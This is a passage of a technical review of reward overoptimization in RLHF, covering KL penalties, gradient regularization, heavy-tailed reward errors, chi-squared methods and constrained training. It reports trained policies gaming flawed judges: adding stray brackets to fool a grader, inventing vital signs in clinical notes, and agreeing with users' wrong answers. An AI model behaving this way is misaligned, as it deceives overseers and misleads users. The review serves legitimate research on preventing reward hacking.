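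The paper also reports that a quadratic curve in √KL fit gold reward about as well as the 2022 formula did. The results are therefore stronger evidence that gold reward rises and then falls as √KL increases than they are for the formula's logarithm.

For the small-λ runs, stopping after a quarter of the data would have preserved most of what a stronger penalty was meant to protect, which fits the 2022 claim. Confirming that claim would require comparing those early checkpoints with strong-penalty runs at the same KL. The researchers plotted both kinds of checkpoint and fitted curves of the same form to them, but the shared form doesn't show that the curves coincide.

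Early stopping is also hard to automate here because win rate was not strongly related to either the training loss or how accurately the policy's implied reward predicted preferences.

### Resetting the reference policy

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports the only comparison in these three projects that shows a clear improvement in the frontier at equal KL. The gain came from reference resets, which replace the reference policy with the current one, usually every 200 training steps.

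In theory, resets should have the same effect as a weaker penalty. The first round of training ends at π_ref·exp(r/λ)/Z. The second multiplies this by exp(r/λ) again, so after k rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(k·r/λ). That is the optimum for a single round with coefficient λ/k. Five rounds at λ = 0.3 should therefore end where one long round at λ = 0.06 does.

The researchers tested this on TL;DR with Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained with a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. By step 1,200, the run at λ = 0.3 with resets and the run at λ = 0.06 without them had similar proxy rewards, as the theory predicts. The run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward.

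In the OpenAI experiment, policies with equal KL and equal gold reward had different proxy rewards, whereas here policies with similar proxy rewards had different gold rewards. In both cases, the result depended partly on the course of training, which the formula for the optimum leaves out.

Resets raised win rates against the human-written summaries for three of the four models. The researchers had searched over several values of λ for each method. The win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, from 68.5% to 76.4% for the 2.8-billion one, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for the 0.5-billion Qwen model. The 1.5-billion Qwen model did no better with resets (82.0%, against 82.5% without). For the smallest Pythia model, resets also gave a higher gold score than every fixed λ at the same KL from the original model, so stopping a fixed-λ run at a different point would not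 have matched them.

The researchers explain this by changes in the gradient, which measures how quickly small changes to the network's weights can raise the reward. The gradient is large just after a reset and shrinks only late in each round, once the reward has leveled off. As it shrinks, the reward model becomes more accurate on the responses the policy is then writing, so the next round starts where the reward is more trustworthy. Resets did little for DPO, changing its win rates by between −1.4 and +1.8 points, perhaps because DPO has no separate reward model whose accuracy could change.

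### Penalizing steep gradients

If small gradients go with accurate rewards, it may be simpler to penalize large ones directly. Gradient regularization maximizes

E[r] − γ·‖∇E[r]‖²,

where ∇E[r] is the gradient, ‖∇E[r]‖ is its length, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. There is no KL term, so the policy may move as far as it likes from the reference.

The slope of the reward is zero at the top of any peak, so the penalty matters on the way up, where the policy must climb a steep slope to reach a narrow peak. Each training step computes the gradient, shifts the weights a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again using the same responses. The difference between the two gradients indicates how to change the weights to reduce the slope, and the update includes a multiple of this difference. The extra calculation takes little time compared with generating the responses. In one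 set of mathematics experiments, it raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generation took 7.4 seconds.

The researchers treat narrow spikes in the proxy reward as errors because they assume that true quality changes gradually between similar responses. For example, if the true rewards of two near-identical answers can differ by at most 0.5 but the proxy scores them 3 apart, the proxy predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 95% of the time, when the true figure is at most 62%. A policy on a sharp peak produces many such pairs, so the reward model must be inaccurate there. The proof assumes continuous actions rather than text, and it does not cover broad, flat regions where the reward model is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their method could steer a policy into such a region.

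The researchers compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the comparisons used to train the reward models and judged the final responses. The researchers tuned the strength of each method and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. The table gives win rates against the dataset's reference responses for three sizes of Qwen 2.5 model.

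| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization had the highest win rate at every model size, but its lead at 1.5 billion parameters is small compared with the variation between repeats. The researchers ran the whole process three times at that size, each time with new supervised models and reward models. The win rate averaged 32.6% for gradient regularization, 30.6% with resets and 30.4% for the KL penalty, which ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%. Resets had the highest win rate in the repeat with the most accurate reward model, at 42.4% against 40.2% for gradient regularization, and the lowest in the other two. This suggests that gradient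 regularization is most useful when the reward model is weak.

The summarization results also call for caution. In single-seed tests of design choices with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, gradient regularization scored at most 58.4%, below both the KL penalty and the resets in the main comparison, though the researchers don't say whether the two sets of runs are comparable. The searches were uneven too. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they list two values of λ for the plain KL penalty, three for resets and one value of γ.

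### Best checkpoints with and without a penalty

The AlpacaFarm results bear on the 2022 claim because they compare best checkpoints rather than final scores. If a KL penalty never raises the frontier, an unpenalized run passes through the same peak before it overoptimizes, so its best checkpoint should be as good as a penalized run's. It was worse by 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 points at the three sizes. At the smallest size, unpenalized training never improved on the supervised model.

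This is the strongest evidence from the three projects against the claim, but the researchers did not compare the runs at equal KL. They could choose the best of up to five penalized runs, which favors the penalty when results are noisy. An unpenalized run also moves quickly away from its starting policy, so its peak may fall between two measurements. A missed peak is unlikely to account for the whole gap if the peak is as broad as in the 2022 experiment.

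Differences in the algorithm may account for more of the discrepancy. In the OpenAI experiment, PPO's limit on each update restrained the policy even in the runs with λ = 0. The 2026 runs made only one update per batch of responses, so such a limit would have had no effect, and their unpenalized policy was less restrained than OpenAI's. Both experiments fit the suggestion in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that training needs some restraint but its form may not matter. Testing this would require running both algorithms on the same reward model and comparing gold reward at equal KL.

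The same paper's experiments with an AI judge show how much larger the effect of a KL penalty can look without early stopping. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and had a model of the same size grade the answers. Unregularized training cut the policy's true accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, whereas training with a KL penalty raised it to 55.5% and gradient regularization raised it to 67.8%. In a similar run, a smaller policy learned to fool the judge by adding stray brackets and tags, and its true accuracy peaked early and then declined. Stopping early would have kept some of the improvement, so the gap between final scores overstates the penalty's contribution.

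*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, October 2026) offers a further check, though it doesn't directly compare the two methods. It studies how to correct an AI judge with a small number of expert labels. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits. Because the judge rewarded complete notes, it overrated notes with invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for the expert. The researchers trained with DPO at a single coefficient, 0.1, and compared judges corrected in different ways after 32, 64 and 128 updates.

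Labels from ordinary notes by the untrained model did not fix the judge. The share of notes with at least three invented vital signs was 0.5% after 32 updates, 15.1% after 64 and 19.8% after 128. Quality rose from 0.651 before training to 0.663 after 32 updates, then fell to 0.563. The penalty built into DPO did not prevent the decline at this strength, but stopping after 32 updates would have. Early stopping would mainly have prevented harm, because the gain at that point was within the margin of error.

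Their second experiment is small enough to calculate the best penalized policy exactly. A 27-billion-parameter model answers trivia questions after a user has suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewards agreement with the user. The untrained model is wrong 3.1% of the time. The optimal policy is wrong 6.4% of the time at λ = 1, 37.7% at λ = 0.25, and 90% at λ = 0.125. Under ideal conditions, stopping an unpenalized run at the right time gives exactly these policies, so early stopping would do no better. Every penalty strength the researchers tried left the model worse than no training. Correcting the judge did help. Dandapanthula and colleagues chose answers to label by sampling from the policy that the flawed judge would produce, with extra weight on the answers that this policy rarely gives. After 256 such labels, the error at λ = 0.25 was 2.1%, compared with 33.5% after the same number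 of labels on the untrained model's own answers.

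## Heavy-tailed reward errors that a KL penalty does not contain

A limit on KL divergence protects against a flawed reward model only if exploiting the flaws takes a lot of divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward model overrates a few rare outputs badly enough, a policy can get an enormous average proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy and performing no better by the true standard. Whether this matters in practice depends on the size and frequency of real reward models' errors.

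### Light and heavy tails

Treat a response's proxy reward as its true quality plus an error. The tail of the error's distribution describes how quickly large errors become rare among the reference policy's responses. Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition: the tail is heavy if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(error > x) → ∞ as x grows.

An error distribution has a heavy tail if large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Otherwise its tail is light, as in normal and exponential distributions. An error above 20 occurs about twice in a billion responses with the exponential tail P(error > x) = e^(−x), but once in 400 with the heavy tail P(error > x) = 1/x².

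### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

By the main theorem, if the reference policy's proxy rewards have a heavy tail and a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. For language models, the proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it does in ordinary RLHF. The proof does not require the reward errors to be independent of true quality.

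One way to build such a policy is to raise the total probability of all responses that score above a high threshold v to c/v, for some constant c, and scale down the probabilities of the other responses slightly to make room. Each of the boosted responses scores more than v, so the mean reward rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about (c/v)·log(1/q), where q is the total probability of those responses under the reference policy. When the tail is heavy, log(1/q) grows more slowly than v, so the divergence shrinks to zero as v rises. This holds for any c, so the mean reward can rise by any amount while the divergence stays close to zero.

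Suppose the chance of a reward above v is 1/v² (for v ≥ 1). The reference policy then scores above a million once in 10¹² responses. Raising that probability to 0.001 makes those responses a billion times likelier, and the divergence is

0.001·ln(10⁹) + 0.999·ln(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats.

With this tail, responses that score above a million average two million, so the mean reward rises by about 2,000. A higher threshold gives even more reward per nat of KL divergence. Putting a probability of one in a million on scores above 10¹² raises the mean reward by two million and adds only 0.00004 nats.

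Raising the penalty coefficient λ does not solve the problem. Even with λ = 1,000, the first move gains 2,000 units of reward and incurs a penalty of only 20. The formula for the best penalized policy reweights each response by exp(r/λ), but here the average of exp(r/λ) is infinite for every λ, so the formula fails and there is no best policy for training to converge to.

With an exponential tail, by contrast, moving a probability of 0.001 onto scores above a million takes almost 1,000 nats of KL and raises the mean score by 1,000. No policy can raise the mean by more than about 0.21 at 0.02 nats, or about 12.6 at 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that with a light tail, bounding KL also bounds the mean, and the possible gain vanishes as KL goes to zero.

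By the same result, if true quality has a light tail, a policy 0.02 nats from the reference policy can hardly be better than it, whatever its proxy reward. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, but the name suggests more damage than the theorem requires. The policy in the example still writes like the reference policy 999 times in 1,000, so training has done serious harm only if the rare overrated outputs are harmful.

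### When the errors are light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors and true quality are light-tailed and independent, and true quality has no upper limit, then the best penalized policy's true quality rises without limit as λ shrinks. The weight exp((quality + error)/λ) splits into one factor for quality and another for error. Because the two are independent, true quality is distributed exactly as it would be with a perfect reward model and the same λ, and the errors only add to the KL.

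Independence is essential here, and it seems not to hold in practice. The paper gives an example in which the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but are large only for ordinary responses. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses within one standard deviation of the average have a normally distributed error with a variance of 4, and the rest have none. A true quality of 6 is a one-in-a-billion event, while an error of 6 on an ordinary response happens about once in 740. Very high scores therefore come almost entirely from ordinary responses with lucky errors. As a developer selects for ever higher scores, average quality approaches one standard deviation above the mean and goes no further. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but even among ordinary responses, a high score favors the better ones.)

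### Measurements on two reward models

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which estimates how heavy a tail is from the largest values in a sample.

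Pythia's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because one outlier was a possible sign of a heavy tail. The researchers gave more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than one that picks tokens at random.

The theorem concerns outputs far too rare to expect in a sample of 16,000, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring text directly, using a method designed to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats of KL and gain only about 0.02 in reward. For comparison, picking the best of 60,000 ordinary samples requires only 10 nats.

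These results suggest that rewards are light-tailed, which does not by itself show that errors are. Kwa and colleagues consider that inference fairly safe, because reward is the sum of quality and error, and heavy-tailed errors could leave a light-tailed sum only if heavy-tailed quality cancelled them out. They acknowledge that a stronger search might still find extreme scores. The evidence also covers just two reward models, neither with more than 7 billion parameters.

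Light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality should not produce the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed in 2022. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments depended on true quality, so that features that earned undeserved reward also made responses worse. They mention heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models as another possibility, but their own measurements favor the first explanation. The rise and fall of gold reward is therefore probably not an instance of catastrophic Goodhart, and a KL limit can still help with it.

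### Consequences for training and for stopping by KL

The theorem establishes that bad policies exist at low KL, but it doesn't show that training finds them. PPO can only reinforce responses that it samples. If the reference policy gives some kind of output a probability of 10⁻¹², two million episodes sampled from that policy have about a two-in-a-million chance of including it. Training would have to reach such outputs gradually, through less extreme responses that the reward model also overrates. Kwa and colleagues write that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. With a fixed KL coefficient, they expect proxy reward and KL to grow together in most cases, so true reward could still improve.

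They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget, including the adaptive coefficient that Ziegler and colleagues used to hold divergence near a target. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how overrated the exploiting responses are. Once the policy has used the whole budget, it can make its exploits more extreme only by lowering quality or exploiting less often. When proxy reward is already high, lowering quality reduces it much less than exploiting less often does. They therefore think it likely that true quality ends up near its starting level, though they have not proved this as a theorem.

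Early stopping by KL also relies on a KL budget. In the example with a tail of 1/v², the policy's KL is only 0.02 nats, so a threshold of 6 or 10 nats would never stop the run. Human spot checks might also miss the problem, because a batch of 100 responses would contain no exploit 90% of the time. The highest individual proxy rewards would be a much better warning sign. KL remains a usable stopping signal when the tails are light.

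A more direct remedy is to cap the reward of each response. If no response can score more than 10 above the average, responses with a total probability of 0.001 can raise the average by at most 0.01. But applying a bounded function to the *average* reward makes the problem worse. Once the function is near its maximum, the objective can improve only through lower KL, and heavy-tailed errors allow a high average with almost no KL. Capping can also distort the goal, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a trading agent that would ignore the difference between large and enormous losses.

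### Chi-squared divergence

Another remedy is to measure divergence differently. Because KL uses the *logarithm* of the probability ratio, an increase by a factor of a billion counts as only 20.7. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

D(π‖π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)².

For the policy at 0.02 nats, D is about 500,000.

With this divergence held to D, a policy can raise the average reward by at most σ·√(2D), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. A tail of 1/v³ is heavy but has a finite σ of 0.87, so the maximum gain at D = 1 is about 1.2, whereas a KL limit would allow an arbitrarily large gain. With a tail of 1/v², σ is infinite and the bound no longer applies. Even then, exploiting extreme scores gains a policy little. At D = 1, it gains about 7 by exploiting scores up to a million and about 10 by exploiting scores up to a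 trillion.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this kind of limit into a guarantee about true reward. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation ρ > 0 on the reference policy's behavior. Measure each in its own standard deviations. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it, and a policy at divergence D can raise the remainder by at most √(2D). It follows that

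true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √(2D)) / ρ.

With ρ = 0.8 and D = 0.5, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. At D = 2, the proxy has to rise by more than 1.2 standard deviations to guarantee any true gain.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework and shows that it implies a penalty strength of σ·√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.8 gives a strength of 0.6σ, and a correlation of 0.99 gives only 0.14σ. Unlike a KL coefficient chosen by trial and error, this strength could be estimated before training from trustworthy ratings of the reference policy's output. But the correlation may be hard to estimate if it depends on rare, extreme errors.

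Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose regulation, as well as in RLHF. In every setting, the proxy correlated with true reward at first, but optimizing it without a penalty reduced true reward below the reference policy's. They penalized divergence from the reference policy in both the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes, using a separate network to estimate the difference. This improved true reward in all four settings. Chi-squared penalties often did better than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the choice of coefficient.

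### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that even when rewards are bounded, a KL penalty is too weak to guard against errors on responses that rarely appear in the comparison data, where the reward model is only guessing. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best KL-penalized policy can make a response up to about exp(R/λ) times more likely than under the reference policy. With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is about 22,000 times. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same strength reduces the limit to roughly 1 + R/λ, or 11.

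In one of the paper's examples, the reference policy gives a safe response, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses have a probability of 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons. One has a true reward of 1, while the other and all remaining responses have a true reward of 0. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then mix them up. If it does, with n = 1,000 and λ = 0.072, the KL-penalized policy gives the zero-reward rare response half the time, so its average true reward is 0.25. Adding the chi-squared term reduces that response's probability to 0.4% and raises the average to 0.49. Raising λ to 0.15 would bring the KL-penalized policy's average to 0.47 in this case, but the paper also constructs a harder case in which no λ works well.

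Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the log of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its log. They prove that, with a suitable λ, the resulting policy falls short of any other policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the other policy's average probability ratio, equal to 1 + 2D. χPO therefore competes with every policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover others badly. The guarantee assumes bounded rewards, so it doesn't apply to unbounded heavy-tailed errors. Huang and colleagues also don't know how to find the best λ from data.

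They compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

| λ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

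χPO is far more forgiving of a small λ or a long run. With λ = 0.05 and one pass, however, the difference is within the margin of error, so a developer who stopped DPO in time would lose little. χPO also got worse with four passes at λ = 0.05. And the same λ does not mean the same restraint, since χPO adds a second penalty and kept its policies much closer to the reference. The table therefore doesn't show whether χPO has higher quality at equal KL.

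### Restricting the search or repairing the reward

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (May 2026) objects to KL penalties, but its objection applies to any such penalty. Limiting KL does not correct the proxy reward, so the developer still optimizes the wrong objective, only over fewer policies. The limit may also exclude good policies that are far from the reference. The paper proposes correcting the reward instead, with a bonus for responses whose neglect would cause high regret if the reward model were somewhat wrong.

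The usual reply is that the penalty is meant to restrict the search. Kwa and colleagues, despite their theorem, say its purpose is to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the model's errors are small. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats a proxy's flaws and the pressure of optimizing it as separate causes of reward hacking, with separate remedies. On that view, a developer can repair the reward and restrict the search at the same time, as Coste and colleagues did when they combined an ensemble with a small KL penalty.

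The May 2026 method itself relies on KL. It allows for larger reward errors as the policy moves away from the reference, and justifies this with a bound on the average error under the new policy:

average error ≤ (KL + log E_ref[e^(t·error)]) / t, for any t > 0,

where "error" means its absolute size and E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses. With light-tailed errors, the second term is finite for small enough t, and KL is a reasonable guide to how far to trust the reward. With heavy-tailed errors it is infinite, and the bound is empty for the same reason that the KL penalty fails.

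In the paper's experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, gold reward peaked at 1.43 with the corrected reward, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. These are each run's highest values, so stopping GRPO or PPO at a different point would not have closed the gap. But the researchers used scores from the gold model to set the size of the correction, and none of the runs included an explicit KL penalty. The results support correcting the reward, but they don't rule out that a KL penalty would still help after the correction.

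## Constrained training of a dialogue model with two rewards

A KL penalty limits how far the whole policy moves, but a developer can also limit each reward separately. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained a small dialogue model on two rewards. The researchers estimated the level at which each reward stopped being a useful measure of quality, then used constraints to hold the rewards near those levels. Two of their constrained methods scored higher than PPO with fixed reward weights and a KL penalty. The experiment is small, and the researchers measured quality with a combined score from automatic metrics, which they chose because it falls when either reward goes too high.

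### Two rewards and an automatic standard

The policy was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It read up to five utterances from DailyDialog, a dataset of written conversations, and wrote the next one. The dataset provided about 35,000 utterances for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing.

One reward was METEOR, a formula that compares a response with the utterance in the dataset by matching words, synonyms and phrasing. For the other, intent, a classifier sorted utterances into categories such as informing, questioning and directing, and a response scored 1 if its category matched that of the dataset's utterance and 0 otherwise. Neither reward came from a model trained on human preferences.

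The usual way to combine such rewards is a composite reward with fixed weights:

r = w_met · METEOR + w_int · intent.

For the PPO baseline, the researchers gave the METEOR score a weight of 0.5 and the intent match a weight of 1. A response with a METEOR score of 0.23 then gets a total reward of 1.115 if its intent matches and 0.115 if it doesn't. The baseline also had a KL penalty, with the adaptive coefficient that Ziegler and colleagues introduced and a KL target of 0.5.

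In place of human ratings, the researchers averaged six other metrics. BLEU, SacreBLEU (a standardized BLEU) and ROUGE-2 measure overlap with the dataset's utterance. The other three measure variety: the number of distinct three-word sequences, the size of the vocabulary and the length of the longest response. The researchers rescaled each metric to between 0 and 1, using the range they had seen when training on one reward at a time, then weighted overlap and variety equally.

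The paper states that the aim was a metric for which Goodhart's law holds with both rewards, not a model of human preferences. The experiment can therefore show how well different methods handle overoptimization, but not how often composite rewards lead to it. Oddly, the length of the longest response makes up a sixth of the score, although earlier experiments treated rewarding length as a typical flaw of reward models.

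### Why one stopping time is not enough

Suppose METEOR stops being informative after 40,000 training steps and intent after 90,000. Stopping at 40,000 steps gives up some real improvement in intent, while stopping at 90,000 overoptimizes METEOR for 50,000 steps. The developer could lower METEOR's weight until both rewards stop being informative at the same step, but this takes several trial runs, and the new weights suit only that length of training.

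The ideal training path from the 2022 comparison makes the problem more precise. After training for a time t without a penalty on rewards r₁ and r₂, with weights w₁ and w₂, the policy is

π_ref(y) · exp(t·w₁·r₁(y) + t·w₂·r₂(y)) / Z.

The policy depends on two numbers, t·w₁ and t·w₂, and stopping later raises both in the same proportion. If the best policy has 6 for the first and 2 for the second, a run with weights of 3 and 1 reaches it at t = 2. A run with both weights set to 1 never reaches it, because the two numbers are always equal. When the second number reaches 2, at t = 2, the policy has trained too little on the first reward. By the time the first number reaches 6, at t = 6, it has trained too much on the second.

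The composite score also doesn't show which reward has been optimized too far, because a rise in one can offset a fall in the other. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the component rewards may even conflict, as when a safety reward favors refusing a request and a helpfulness reward favors answering it.

### Estimating the proxy points

The researchers wanted to find each reward's proxy point, the reward value at which quality peaks. They ran PPO on METEOR alone and on intent alone, with five random seeds each, and left out the KL penalty because it could have kept the policy from reaching the peak. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell.

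These separate peaks may be the wrong targets for training on both rewards, because the rewards are correlated and training on one also changes the other. For example, suppose quality is (2a − a²) + (2b − b²), where a and b are the two rewards, so that the best value of each is 1. If training on a alone also raises b, but only half as fast, then b is at 0.5 when a reaches 1. Quality keeps improving as b rises further, and peaks at a = 1.2. A run on b alone peaks at b = 1.2 for the same reason, so a developer who used 1.2 as the target for both would push both rewards too far.

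To allow for this, the researchers combined the measurements from all ten runs and fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface that predicts the evaluation score from the METEOR and intent scores, ignoring regions with little data. The surface peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, which differed from the peaks found for each reward separately. They attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards. But an interaction between the rewards' effects on quality would also shift the joint peak, for instance if a high METEOR score is harmful only when the intent score is also high.

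The joint proxy point is predicted from the fitted surface, and none of the runs had reached it. The researchers fitted a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, which has at least 66 coefficients, to 20 measurements from each of ten runs. When they refitted it with ten and with five measurements per run, the peak stayed in the same region. Five per run gives only 50 data points, too few to determine 66 coefficients, so the agreement supports the peak's rough location more than its exact position.

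The 200 measurements took little effort with automatic metrics, but a developer who relied on human raters would probably have to map the surface with fewer points.

### The constrained problem

Let v₁ and v₂ be the policy's average METEOR and intent rewards, and θ₁ and θ₂ their targets. A constrained problem has an objective v₀ to maximize and a condition on each of the other quantities:

maximize v₀ subject to v₁ ≥ θ₁ and v₂ ≥ θ₂.

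The usual approach combines these into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = v₀ + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂).

Training changes the policy to raise L and changes the multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ to lower it. If a reward is below its target, its bracket is negative, so increasing its multiplier lowers L. The larger multiplier then gives the policy more reason to raise that reward. If the reward is above its target, the multiplier shrinks. In its simplest form the update is

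μ_i ← μ_i + η(θ_i − v_i),

where η is a learning rate. With conditions of the form "at least", the multiplier can't go below zero. With the stricter condition v_i = θ_i it can, and a negative multiplier makes the policy lower the reward.

Two of the methods use the negative KL divergence from the reference policy as the objective v₀. Once both rewards have targets, there is no reason to raise their sum further, but many policies could meet those targets, so training needs a way to choose among them. Gao and colleagues had described KL as a resource that a policy uses up to gain reward. In line with this view, Moskovitz and colleagues look for the policy that meets the targets with the least KL. Without the targets, the best policy under this objective would be the reference policy itself.

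In practice, noisy multipliers made training unstable. The researchers therefore passed each multiplier through a function f that limits its size, and mixed the three signals with weights that always add up to 2:

- f(μ₁) for METEOR,
- f(μ₂) for intent,
- 2 − f(μ₁) − f(μ₂) for negative KL.

The function f is the sigmoid σ from the reward-model loss (values between 0 and 1) for inequality constraints, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh (values between −1 and 1), for equality constraints. The researchers found that the multipliers worked better with little or no momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. With more momentum, a weight could stay high long after its reward had reached the target. They checked the constraints against rewards the policy had actually received, because the network's reward predictions were unreliable early in training.

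### Four variants

| Method | What training seeks | Role of the proxy points |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Least KL | Each reward must reach at least its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Least KL | Each reward must equal its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards, within a KL limit | No reward may exceed its proxy point |
| PPO-SAT | Rewards close to their proxy points | Targets, with a penalty for missing them |

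μ-PPO pushes on a reward mainly while it is below its proxy point. Because the rewards are correlated, training on one can carry the other past its proxy point, and μ-PPO has no way to push it back. The sigmoid adds to the problem. It is always positive, and equals 0.5 when the multiplier is zero, so some upward pressure remains even after a reward has met its target.

ξ-PPO can push in both directions, which keeps the rewards closer to their targets but means that the multipliers have to keep adjusting. (The name comes from the symbol ξ, which the paper uses for multipliers on equality constraints.)

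All-PPO is the closest to an ordinary cap on rewards. It maximizes the usual composite reward while its multipliers discourage any reward from exceeding its proxy point, so the objective and the constraints push the same rewards in opposite directions.

PPO-SAT has no multipliers. It replaces the composite reward with

−w₁(r₁ − θ₁)² − w₂(r₂ − θ₂)²,

and the developer must choose the weights in advance, as in ordinary PPO. The published algorithm applies this formula to the rewards of individual responses, which suits the intent reward badly. With a target of 0.48, a response that matches the intent has a squared error of 0.52², or 0.270, and one that misses has 0.48², or 0.230. The lowest penalty goes to a policy that never matches the intent at all, even though the goal is an average of 0.48. Methods with multipliers avoid this because they constrain the average.

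### A multiplier update by hand

The following invented example applies the simple update to the intent reward in ξ-PPO. The target is 0.48, the learning rate η is 5 and the multiplier starts at 0.20. METEOR stays at its target and its multiplier stays at zero, so the weight on KL is 2 minus the weight on intent.

| Average intent | Change in multiplier | New multiplier | Weight on intent | Weight on KL |
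|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.40 | 5 × 0.08 = +0.40 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.46 |
| 0.54 | 5 × (−0.06) = −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 0.54 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.54 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.29 | 2.29 |

At first, intent is 0.08 below its target, so its weight rises from 0.20 to 0.54 and the pull towards the reference policy weakens. Intent then overshoots its target, reaching 0.54. The multiplier falls, but the weight on intent stays positive for one more round, so training keeps rewarding intent even though it is already too high. The weight becomes negative only at the last update. With an inequality constraint, the multiplier would stop at zero, and only the KL term would bring intent down.

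This delay between a violation and the response to it can cause oscillation. The published algorithm also scales each change in a multiplier by the slope of tanh or σ, so a multiplier that has grown large shrinks slowly.

If the targets are out of reach and both rewards stay below them for long enough, f(μ₁) and f(μ₂) approach 1 and the weight on KL approaches zero. Training then becomes unrestrained reward maximization, which the constraints are meant to prevent.

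### Results

The researchers ran each method with five seeds for 128,000 steps. For a fair comparison, they chose the fixed weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten trial runs each, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO had the highest final evaluation score, slightly ahead of μ-PPO, and both did better than PPO, PPO-SAT and All-PPO. The paper plots these results as curves, with scores from about 0.58 to 0.70.

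The constraints mostly worked as intended. ξ-PPO approximately hit both targets, μ-PPO met or exceeded them, and All-PPO stayed below its ceilings. In μ-PPO, the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain why μ-PPO performed slightly worse than ξ-PPO. The researchers attribute All-PPO's weaker result to its conflicting objective. All-PPO's multipliers and rewards swung widely in single runs, although this was not visible in averages over several runs. METEOR's multiplier also oscillated in ξ-PPO, but with long stable periods.

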